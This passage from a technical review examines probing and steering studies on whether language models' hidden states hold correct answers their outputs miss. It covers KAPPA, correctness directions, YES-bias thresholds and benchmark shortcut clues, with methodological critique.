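| Llama, GSM8K | 32.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
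| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 59.9 | 61.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen, BBH-Algorithmic | 51.7 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 47.8 | 49.6 | 49.2 |

Every gain except Qwen's 0.2 points on BBH-Algorithmic was statistically significant in a test over the ten sets. The test accounts for the random choice of wrong options, but not for the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

Applying KAPPA at more layers doesn't always help. At six layers, it lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU Social Sciences from 74.0% to 70.5%. It also lowered agreement with the knowledge probe, which it is meant to increase, from 90.6% to 86.0%.

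Park and colleagues compare KAPPA with two other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Contrastive activation addition takes the average difference between hidden states after a correct letter and after an incorrect one, and adds it to every question's hidden state. DoLA adjusts the output by comparing the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. On GSM8K, Llama scored 32.9% with contrastive activation addition, 33.2% with DoLA, and up to 36.6% with KAPPA.

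Contrastive activation addition is a weak baseline here because it adds the same vector for every question. The correct letter changes from question to question, so averaging across questions removes most of what distinguishes A from B. KAPPA moves each state towards the option that the knowledge probe scores highest for that question.

The experiments show that changing the prediction coordinates changes the model's answers, so these directions influence its choice. They don't show that the model had been storing the knowledge probe's answer to use in choosing its own. KAPPA writes the probe's answer into the hidden state, and could do the same with the answer of a classifier less accurate than the model. This happened with Qwen3 14B on GSM8K, where the unchanged model scored 63.5% and the knowledge probe 56.6%. Applying KAPPA at one layer raised agreement between the model and the probe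 from 63.5% to 73.8% and lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

### Other benchmarks and free answers

KAPPA transfers only partly between benchmarks, which suggests that the knowledge subspace doesn't represent correct answers in general. For Llama, probes trained on GSM8K or on BBH's language tasks brought small gains and larger losses on BBH-Algorithmic, especially on questions about when someone could have been somewhere. On BBH's language tasks, probes trained on GSM8K or BBH-Algorithmic helped with dates and with reading tables about penguins, but did more harm than good on film recommendations and humorous misspellings of names. Park and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on whether the tasks need similar skills. KAPPA also transfers to different answer symbols and numbers of options, so its probes must learn more than a preference for a particular letter.

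An earlier version of the study tested an older model, Llama 2 7B, on questions with two options. Probes trained on MMLU and ARC-Challenge raised the model's accuracy on BBH by up to 4 points. Probes trained on BBH itself raised it by about 19 points, from 50.9% to 69.8%. Most of the benefit depended on training on questions from the same benchmark, as it did for Panchal's predictors and those of Chételat and colleagues.

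That version also compared lettered answers with answers in the model's own words. Park and colleagues removed the options from 1,759 BBH questions and had another language model judge the replies. Llama 2 answered 25.0% correctly, or about 440 questions. It chose the wrong answer on 201 of these, nearly half, when given two options.

This is good evidence, independent of any probe, of a problem with the lettered output. Some of the free answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model could clearly produce many correct answers whose letters it didn't choose. KAPPA reduced the share of such cases from 11.4% to 5.1%. It also raised accuracy on the free-form questions from 25.0% to 29.1%, although its probes were trained only on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning the model reached 36.0%.

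### What the labels can teach the probe

The knowledge probe trains on labelled questions from the same benchmark as the test, so it can learn regularities in how the benchmark was made. An obvious one in BBQ is that "can't be determined" is the correct option on half the questions in the full benchmark. For example, one question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Unless the passage gives a clue, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined.

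Suppose half the questions contain a clue, and a model that avoids "undetermined" gets 90% of those right but only 20% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 55%. A probe that has learned to choose "undetermined" more often might get 80% of both kinds right. The 25-point overall gain would come from a better estimate of how often that option is correct. The probe could learn this even if the option's position varies, provided the hidden state shows which letter belongs to "undetermined".

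The gain might also be real, since the hidden state may encode that the passage contains no clue even when the model picks the stereotypical answer. One could test this by adding a constant to the output logit of whichever letter is next to "undetermined", and choosing the constant on the probe's training questions. If this constant recovered most of the 29.3 points, the probe would have added little beyond how often that option is correct.

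Park and colleagues don't report such a baseline in their main results or appendices, and they don't train a classifier on the answer letters' logits with the same labels. They compare the prediction subspace with the unembedding rows, but that doesn't measure how accurate a corrected output would be. Chételat and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the letters' logits added little, so a preference for certain letters seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points. However, their benchmarks didn't include TruthfulQA or BBQ, and a regression on the letters can't correct a tendency to avoid a type of option whose letter changes between questions.

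TruthfulQA has a similar problem, because its answers contain clues to which one is correct. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) found that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The knowledge probes' 76.3% and 80.1% are close to this, although they come from a version with four options per question. Such clues could also explain why the probe's accuracy varies less with model size than the output's. From Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 32B, output accuracy rose by 23 points, from 56.5% to 79.5%, but the probe's rose by only about ten. Park and colleagues suggest that small models acquire much of the larger models' knowledge through distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) but don't learn to use it. If the wording alone reveals many of the answers, a probe on small models' hidden states would be accurate even without that knowledge.

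The earlier experiments on BBH also give reason for caution. Guessing between two options gives 50%, but Llama 2 scored 4.5% on a task about following directions, 5.0% on one about who is lying and 21.0% on one about schedules. KAPPA raised these scores to 99.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Simply reversing the model's answers would have given 95.5%, 95.0% and 79.0%. These three tasks account for about two-thirds of KAPPA's average gain over all 20 tasks.

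A model can score 5% by working out the answer and then choosing the opposite, or by always preferring one kind of option on a test where the other kind is nearly always correct. In either case, reversing the model's answers would have achieved most of what the probes did there, using only one label per task to indicate that the answers needed reversing.

Controls could narrow down what the knowledge probe has learned. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) applies several to a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. The probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with about 0.5 when trained on shuffled labels and at most 0.58 for a classifier given only the question's length. For the knowledge probe, a more informative control would be a classifier given only the text of the options, since it could learn the answer patterns of BBQ and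 TruthfulQA without access to the question.

KAPPA still improved on the unchanged model when Park and colleagues trained its probes on only 10% of the data. With that many labels, the probes may have found a strong signal about the correct answer in the hidden states or may just have learned that "undetermined" is often right, so the result doesn't show which explains the improvement.

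## A correctness direction estimated from fifty questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested how well a probe does on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Their probe is unusually simple, a single direction that they estimate from fifty labelled questions. Two texts of the study share a preprint number. The PDF, *Correctness Is a Direction*, covers five models and reports that the direction picks correct answers far better than the models' output does. The abstract page, titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models, adds stronger ways of reading the output, and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. It gives no revision date.

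### Averaging the differences between right and wrong answers

According to the PDF, the software appends one candidate answer to the question, takes the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer and scales it to length 1. Call the result h(Q, A). For each of the fifty questions, it subtracts the average state of the K incorrect answers from the state of the correct one:

d = h(Q, correct answer) − (1/K) Σ h(Q, incorrect answer k)

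The correctness direction δ is the average of the fifty differences, again scaled to length 1. To answer a new question, the software scores every candidate with a dot product and picks the highest:

score(A) = δ · h(Q, A)

Estimating the direction takes fifty labelled questions, but choosing the layer takes more. Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer using a fifth of the held-out questions and tested on the rest. A fifth of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions is about 234, more than four times the number used to estimate the direction.

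Subtracting the incorrect answers is essential. Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the state after an empty answer, which gives a direction from "no answer" to "correct answer". This direction is much more consistent across questions, as measured by a signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the average difference divided by its typical standard deviation in a single dimension. For Gemma 2 2B, the ratio was 27.2 with the empty answer and 10.1 with the incorrect ones. But subtracting the empty answer gave only 27.6% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, close to guessing, while subtracting the incorrect answers gave 66.5%.

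Adding any answer, right or wrong, moves the hidden state in much the same way. Suppose a correct answer moves it by (9, 1) and an incorrect one by (11, −1). The first number mostly reflects that there is an answer at all and varies with the wording, while the second reflects whether the answer is right. If correct answers move the state by (10, 1) on average, scoring along that direction gives the incorrect answer a higher score, 109 against 91. Averaging the differences between correct and incorrect answers over many questions cancels the first number and leaves the direction (0, 1), which gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the incorrect one −1.

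At one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the two directions were almost the same, and the "no answer" version did better, with 58.0% against 53.2%. But the figures for this layer look unreliable. The correct answer reportedly had the highest score on 53.2% of the questions and the lowest on 54.0%, which add up to more than 100%. That can happen only if all the candidates sometimes tie.

A trained probe adds little to a direction computed from average hidden states. Logistic regression on the same hidden states came within 2.1 points of the direction's accuracy. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already proposed a mean-difference probe for true and false statements, which was about as accurate as logistic regression and found directions with more influence on the models' outputs. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues found a similar result in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion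 parameters. After reducing the hidden states to a few dimensions, they classified each answer by whether its state was closer to the average correct or the average incorrect state. The AUROC was within 0.02 of a trained probe's. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the full-data AUROC.

### Five models compared with cloze scoring

The PDF compares the direction with length-normalised cloze scoring, which also processes each candidate separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ARC-Challenge and the gain in points on both benchmarks. The TruthfulQA gains come from a direction estimated on TruthfulQA itself:

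| Model | Cloze, ARC-Challenge | Direction, ARC-Challenge | Gain, ARC-Challenge | Gain, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0 | 44.7 | 9.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 61.1 | 20.1 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4 | 66.5 | 22.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 59.0 | 13.4 | 51.7 |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the models represent which answer is correct but fail to use this information in their output. The method was less successful on other tasks. On HellaSwag, which suits cloze scoring well, a direction estimated from HellaSwag questions raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score by 6.4 points but lowered Gemma's by 4.7 and Llama 3.2 1B's by 16.4. The method also failed to improve results on answers that a model had written itself. Using the direction to choose among five such answers to each TriviaQA question gave 35.3% accuracy,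 compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever there was one. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones used to estimate the direction.

Cloze scoring is a weak baseline on ARC-Challenge because many of the questions ask for a comparison. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as one of the options. Nobody can tell whether "puppy" is right without seeing the other options. About 31% of ARC-Challenge questions are similarly hard to answer when the model sees each option separately.

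The direction is also applied to each candidate separately, so the PDF's comparison supports the claim that the hidden state after a candidate answer contains information about correctness that the candidate's probability does not capture. But a model that does badly when candidates are presented separately may still choose the right letter when given the whole list.

### Twelve models compared with lettered scoring

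The abstract page reports this missing comparison. The direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and knowledge benchmark, so the PDF's main result largely holds up with more models. But the direction scored below the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

Picking the best of several baselines slightly favours the output, since chance can raise the highest score. This might matter where the difference is only 3.4 points, but it can hardly explain why the direction lost all 36 comparisons. On these benchmarks, showing the model all the options and reading its output for the option letters gives more correct answers than the direction does. The gains over cloze scoring therefore don't show that the model encodes correct answers it can't output.

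Because lettered scoring also changes the prompt, the losses don't prove that hidden states contain less information than the letter logits. Proving that would require reading the hidden states from the lettered prompt too. Park and colleagues did this with their knowledge probes, which were about as accurate as the output on ARC-Challenge and most of MMLU. Hidden states therefore add little on knowledge questions beyond the best reading of the output, whether researchers keep the candidates separate or list all the options together.

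Cho and colleagues report a similar split between benchmarks when comparing probes with other output scores. On TruthfulQA, their probes clearly beat P(True) and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. The probes and these scores performed about equally well on standard question-answering datasets.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA is also the exception on Armstrong and colleagues' abstract page. The direction outperformed the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage for Qwen2.5-14B.

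To test what the direction picks up there, Armstrong and colleagues estimated an answer-only direction, for which they never showed the model the question. It reached 0.96 of the ordinary direction's accuracy. If the ordinary direction were 75% accurate, for example, the answer-only direction would be 72% accurate.

The shortcuts in TurnTrout's decision tree can't explain this result, because they depend on comparing the options, for example to find the odd one out. The direction scores each answer separately, so the clue has to be in the answer itself. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in the newer version of TruthfulQA, which has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. They gave a logistic regression six features of each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly,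 compared with 50% for guessing. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the correct answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the incorrect ones do.

A mean-difference direction can easily learn this. If correct answers contain more negations on average, the average difference between correct and incorrect states will point partly towards negation. The direction is less able than a trained probe to memorise individual examples, but Armstrong and colleagues go further and argue in the PDF that it can't overfit to misleading features the way a trained probe can.

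*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, argues that models had not exploited its shortcuts much. Nearly all the models tested did better with two options than with the original longer lists, even though longer lists give more opportunity to find the odd one out. This is reassuring about the output of models that get no training on the benchmark, but it doesn't apply to a probe, which learns from labelled examples of exactly these answers.

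Even so, the answer-only result doesn't prove that the direction captures only style. Many TruthfulQA answers are complete claims, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine." A model can recognise this claim as true without seeing the question, but the answer also opens with a negation. If the direction responds to the truth of the claim, the model has knowledge that its output doesn't reflect. If it responds to the "No", the gain comes from how people wrote the benchmark.

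Questions on which the two clues conflict can separate these explanations. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 questions about misconceptions in which the false answer has the negation, hedging or extra length. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to follow the wording. Training on 476 TruthfulQA pairs with most of the clues removed raised this to 45.0%. A correctness direction should do well on these questions if it tracks truth and fall below 50% if it tracks wording.

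The answer-only score also changes how much one should make of the ordinary score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input allows:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a probe at 75%, an answer-only floor of 72% and a ceiling of 100%, the share is 3/28, or about 11%, so access to the question would add very little to the probe's accuracy. A floor from the model's hidden states is stricter than one from word counts, because it also includes the model's stored information about the claims.

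Other benchmarks need this control too, though the clues in their options are usually weaker. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone. It reached 83% accuracy on the two-option TruthfulQA and 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Part of a probe's accuracy on MMLU could therefore come from clues in the options.

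### Directions from different benchmarks

Probes often transfer poorly between benchmarks, and comparing their directions may help explain why. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. In both Llama models and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all the similarities were between −0.16 and 0.16. The highest in any model was 0.31, between ARC-Challenge and MMLU biology in Qwen 2.5 7B. They conclude that models represent factual correctness and truthfulness in largely independent subspaces.

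The transfer results don't fit well with the idea that the two directions represent independent kinds of correctness. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the ARC-Challenge direction beat cloze scoring by 20.4 points on MMLU biology, even though it was nearly perpendicular to the biology direction, which gained nothing. If the two were independent, the biology direction should have worked better on biology. It probably did worse because it was estimated from only 10 to 30 questions.

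Random error lowers the similarity between any two estimated directions. If the differences were pure noise with standard deviation σ in each of D dimensions, their average over N questions would have a length of about σ√(D/N). For Llama 3.2 1B, with 2,048 dimensions and fifty questions, noise alone would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6.4. The reported ratio was 8.1. Two directions estimated from separate sets of fifty ARC-Challenge questions would then have an expected similarity of about 1 − 6.4²/8.1² = 0.38. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the same calculation gives 0.68. These rough figures are a better baseline than 1 for the similarities between benchmarks. Random error of this size can't explain the values near zero, but a TruthfulQA direction that mostly follows the wording of the answers would probably not resemble one from ARC-Challenge.

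Studies with more training data still find large differences between tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to judge models' own answers on seven datasets. For Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test general knowledge, was above 0.7. The similarity between probes had a correlation of 0.59 with how well they transferred.

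Training on several datasets helps mainly when they include the kind of question being tested. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, directions from a single dataset had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, and joint training raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, performance dropped substantially. When they added the seventh to the training data, the probe performed almost as well as one trained on that dataset alone.

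## A model that answers YES to everything

A model's choice on a yes-or-no question depends on a single number, the difference between the YES and NO logits, which makes it easier to see where a correct answer gets lost between the hidden states and the reply. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces this path for logic questions. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and its logits did so with 0.887.

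Each question lists premises and a candidate conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows. The questions come from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 subject areas, which gives 600 valid conclusions. A language model turned these into 600 invalid ones with a single edit to each, usually a negation. Always answering YES is therefore correct half the time. Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to 503 invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules, and changing the order of YES and NO in the prompt made no difference.

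### The margin and its threshold

The margin is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. With u for a token's row in the unembedding matrix and n for the normalised last hidden state, it is

m = z(YES) − z(NO) = (u(YES) − u(NO)) · n

Direct querying gives YES when m is above zero and NO when it is below. Six made-up margins show how a model can rank conclusions well and still answer YES to all of them:

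| Is the conclusion valid? | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| No | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 2.9 | YES | YES |
| No | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| No | 2.0 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But all six margins are positive, so the model gets only three answers right. Moving the threshold to 2.7 gives five right answers without changing any margin.

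The threshold offset measures how far the margins lie from the point where the answer flips. It is the average margin divided by the margins' standard deviation, here 3.0 / 0.65 = 4.6. Qwen3-0.6B's real margins also had an offset of 4.6, and all of them were positive.

Villuri and colleagues also make a general argument that information about validity can be lost, but not gained, between the last hidden state and the answer. The last hidden state determines the margin, and the margin determines the answer. Someone who knows the margin can work out the answer, so they can predict validity at least as well as someone who knows only the answer. By the same reasoning, the last hidden state is at least as informative as the margin. If the answer is always YES, it contains no information about validity, however much the margin contains.

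This argument doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will beat the margin. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B reads layer 18 instead of the last layer, at the answer token, which comes one step after the token that produces the margin. Some of the difference between 0.964 and 0.887 could come from the different layer or token.

### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the AUROCs of the margin and the probe can help to explain why:

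| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

"Absent" may be too strong for the last case, because a low probe score means only that a linear classifier finds little information about the answer at the layers it reads. The model might still work out the answer if it could reason first.

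Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated. The probe's AUROC is 0.464 above guessing and the margin's is 0.387 above, about five-sixths of the probe's advantage. The remaining 0.076 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096) counts as concealed.

### Repairing the answers with one number

If the threshold is the main problem, moving it should correct most of the wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was always close to 2.93, so the model's bias toward YES hardly depended on the structure.

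Subtracting the median margin also gave 81.0%. This method is very similar to batch calibration and needs no labelled questions, but it does require knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from blank inputs, reached only 55.9%. Its estimates varied by up to two standard deviations between blank inputs, so the model's preference for YES on real questions apparently can't be measured without real content.

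Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples changed the ranking somewhat, since the margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margins achieved, so reasoning must do more than correct a bias.

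Larger models in the same family had less to repair:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with direct querying | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues attribute the rise from 84.8% to 94.2% to calibration, but direct querying had already reached 94.3% with no correction, so the whole gain came from reading the logits instead of the reply.

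The probe still has a small advantage in the larger models. It corrected about 52 of the 82 wrong answers from Qwen3-4B, but it also missed about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, so overall accuracy rose only from 93.2% to 95.0%.

Villuri and colleagues consider the offset a property of small models that appears in pretraining. Before instruction training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an offset of 2.6, while the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none. But badly placed thresholds also occur in much larger models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computes the right answer and how much the tool helps, so the researchers could estimate where each model switches from No to Yes. The estimate was reliable for 21 models that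 answered without reasoning, and 18 of these said Yes too rarely. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, erred in opposite directions.

A biased margin can also have more than one cause. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "No" meant using the tool. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "No" explained most of the bias, while the other 12 were also biased against recommending the tool itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly separates sources of bias in ten frontier models and finds that the largest apparent biases come almost entirely from surface features of the question format.

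### Different prompts and arbitrary labels

Villuri and colleagues tested whether the offset explains why accuracy changes with the prompt, using five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). When the offset was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was close to 50%.

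Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model whose margins are all on one side of the threshold must score 50% on a balanced test. More informatively, the ranking changed much less than the accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, fitting a threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 points. A threshold from one phrasing gave 77 to 83% accuracy on another when their offsets were similar, but only 63 to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

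The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, for example B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one order of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03, which means that in about 97% of pairs the invalid conclusion had a higher margin than the valid one. Changing the threshold can't fix this. If valid conclusions have margins of −3 and −2 and invalid ones have 2 and 3, a threshold at zero gets every question wrong, and even the best threshold gets only half right, by giving every question the same answer. Reversing all the answers would work, but requires knowing that the labels are swapped. The model seems to judge the conclusion correctly and then attach the judgement to the wrong letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies this second step separately from the choice of option.

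Reversed rankings also occur with ordinary words. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked base models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false. Linear probes ranked the statements perfectly in every base model, but the model's own margin between "True" and "False" had an AUROC of about 0.27 in Apertus 1.5 8B and 0.71 in OLMo 2 7B. Laubrock points out that a shifted threshold can't explain an AUROC below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised both AUROCs to at least 0.99.

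By the three diagnoses, the answer is at least partly concealed in these two base models, but the perfect probe scores may be misleading. Every statement in the probe's training data contained a negation, so the probe could have learned to detect whether the city and country match and give the opposite answer, even if the model's hidden states did not reflect the "not". Laubrock also found that probes trained on statements without negation mostly ranked negated ones in the wrong order, with AUROCs of about 0.16 and 0.18, which fits this explanation. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe reached 0.98 in Apertus and 0.69 in OLMo 2, so the training seems to have changed how the models represent negated statements as well as how they answer.

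### What a probe can learn without the premises

The logic probe had to work on structures that were missing from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. Villuri and colleagues also chose the layer using only the training structures. But a conclusion can look implausible by itself, and a probe can learn to recognise that without checking whether it follows from the premises. They measured how much this contributes by giving classifiers less information:

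| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Text representation from a separate language encoder | 0.642 |
| Hidden state after the conclusion without premises | 0.817 |
| Hidden state after the conclusion with another question's premises | 0.828 |
| Hidden state after the full question | 0.962 |

The probe gets more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing from the conclusion alone, mainly because most of the invalid conclusions contain an added or removed negation. It could detect these edits without the premises with an AUROC of 0.933. When the edit instead swapped the roles of two people or things and kept the same words, the probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether a conclusion follows, but the overall score of 0.964 overstates how much.

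A maze task removes such clues completely. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and the model judges whether a given final position is correct. Every wrong position is the correct one for another question, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

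On mazes with four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the diagnosis is "absent". With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing was missing from the margin, compared with about a sixth on the logic questions. A bad threshold therefore explains least on the mazes, which are the best-controlled task. However, the maze scores are low and come from a very small model.

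Controls matter even more when a model writes its own conclusions, because visible features of the reply may show that it is wrong. Villuri and colleagues compared probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the reply, such as its length and whether it was complete. For Qwen3-4B, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.970 under two definitions of a correct answer, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without hidden states.

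Surface features don't always work this well. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier using 202 features of the wording and length of questions and answers had an AUROC of only 0.585 when predicting whether a model's second attempt would be correct. The features added nothing to a baseline that included the model's output probabilities and stated confidence.

### Why one threshold can't explain every gap

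The threshold explains why a model that ranks candidates well can have poor accuracy. It can't explain differences in AUROC or in the within-question measure that Gekhman and colleagues used, because both depend only on the ranking. Adding the same constant to every candidate's margin doesn't change the difference between two candidates for the same question, so the probe's 40% average advantage in their experiment must have another cause.

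A bias toward YES that differs between questions also cancels when candidates are compared within the same question, but it can lower an AUROC computed over all questions together. Suppose the model's bias toward YES is stronger on history questions than on science questions. Wrong answers about history may then score higher than right answers about science, even if the model ranks the candidates correctly within every question.

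Biases that differ between candidates don't cancel. *Steering off Course* (2025) shows that one can easily arise when software adds up raw logits instead of log probabilities. Adding 20 to every token's logit gives a three-token answer 60 extra points and a one-token answer only 20. This raised scores on TruthfulQA, where the correct answer is often the longest. The same error had made DoLA, one of the methods Park and colleagues compared with KAPPA, appear to improve results on that benchmark.

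Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labels but used none for their output scores. This difference could account for some of the remaining gap, because a probe can learn from labels which kinds of answer tend to be correct, which no single threshold on the margin can do.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

A probe for detecting errors should be compared with the confidence already available from the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after removing what confidence can predict. The probes were used to predict the loss on each next token from models' hidden states on Wikipedia text. This loss is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. Carmichael ranked the tokens by probe score and by loss, removed the part of each ranking that could be predicted from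 the model's highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector, and correlated what was left.

For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the signal (range 43.8% to 75.8%). This figure may differ for multiple-choice questions. Loss is closely tied to confidence by definition, because a model that gives a token a probability of 0.99 has a very low loss whenever that token comes next.

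Carmichael also applied the probes, without retraining them, to medical exam questions, TruthfulQA and questions about short passages. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of answers, the errors that only the probe caught usually made up 11 to 13% of all errors. This doesn't establish that the probe helps on these questions, because flagging 20% of answers at random would also catch about a fifth of the errors that confidence missed. If confidence missed two-thirds of all errors, that would be about 13% of the total.

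*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares probes with features of the question instead. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and predict whether its answer will be correct. The baselines use the question's words, its length, any year it mentions, its subject and an estimate of its difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best baseline by 9.6 percentage points on TriviaQA, 4.4 on PopQA and only 2.4 on ConfabQA, a new set of questions about well-known, obscure and recent facts.

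For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was much larger, at 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the similarly sized Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Part of the probe's advantage on Llama comes from predicting when the model will refuse to answer, but 20.8 and 17.7 points remained after Kazei left out the refusals. One possible reason is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

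Llama 3.2 3B was also one of the models in which Carmichael found almost no signal beyond output confidence, with a remaining correlation of 0.091. Kazei's baselines don't include the model's output, so the two results could both hold if the hidden states mostly contain information that also shows in the model's confidence. This is only one possible explanation, because the two studies also predict different things.

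*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* combines both controls. Its probes read the beginning of a reply, before the model states an answer. A baseline using the output's log probabilities and six features of the question had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05.

A probe may detect its target very accurately without predicting whether the model's answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

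## How the model chooses an option and then finds its letter

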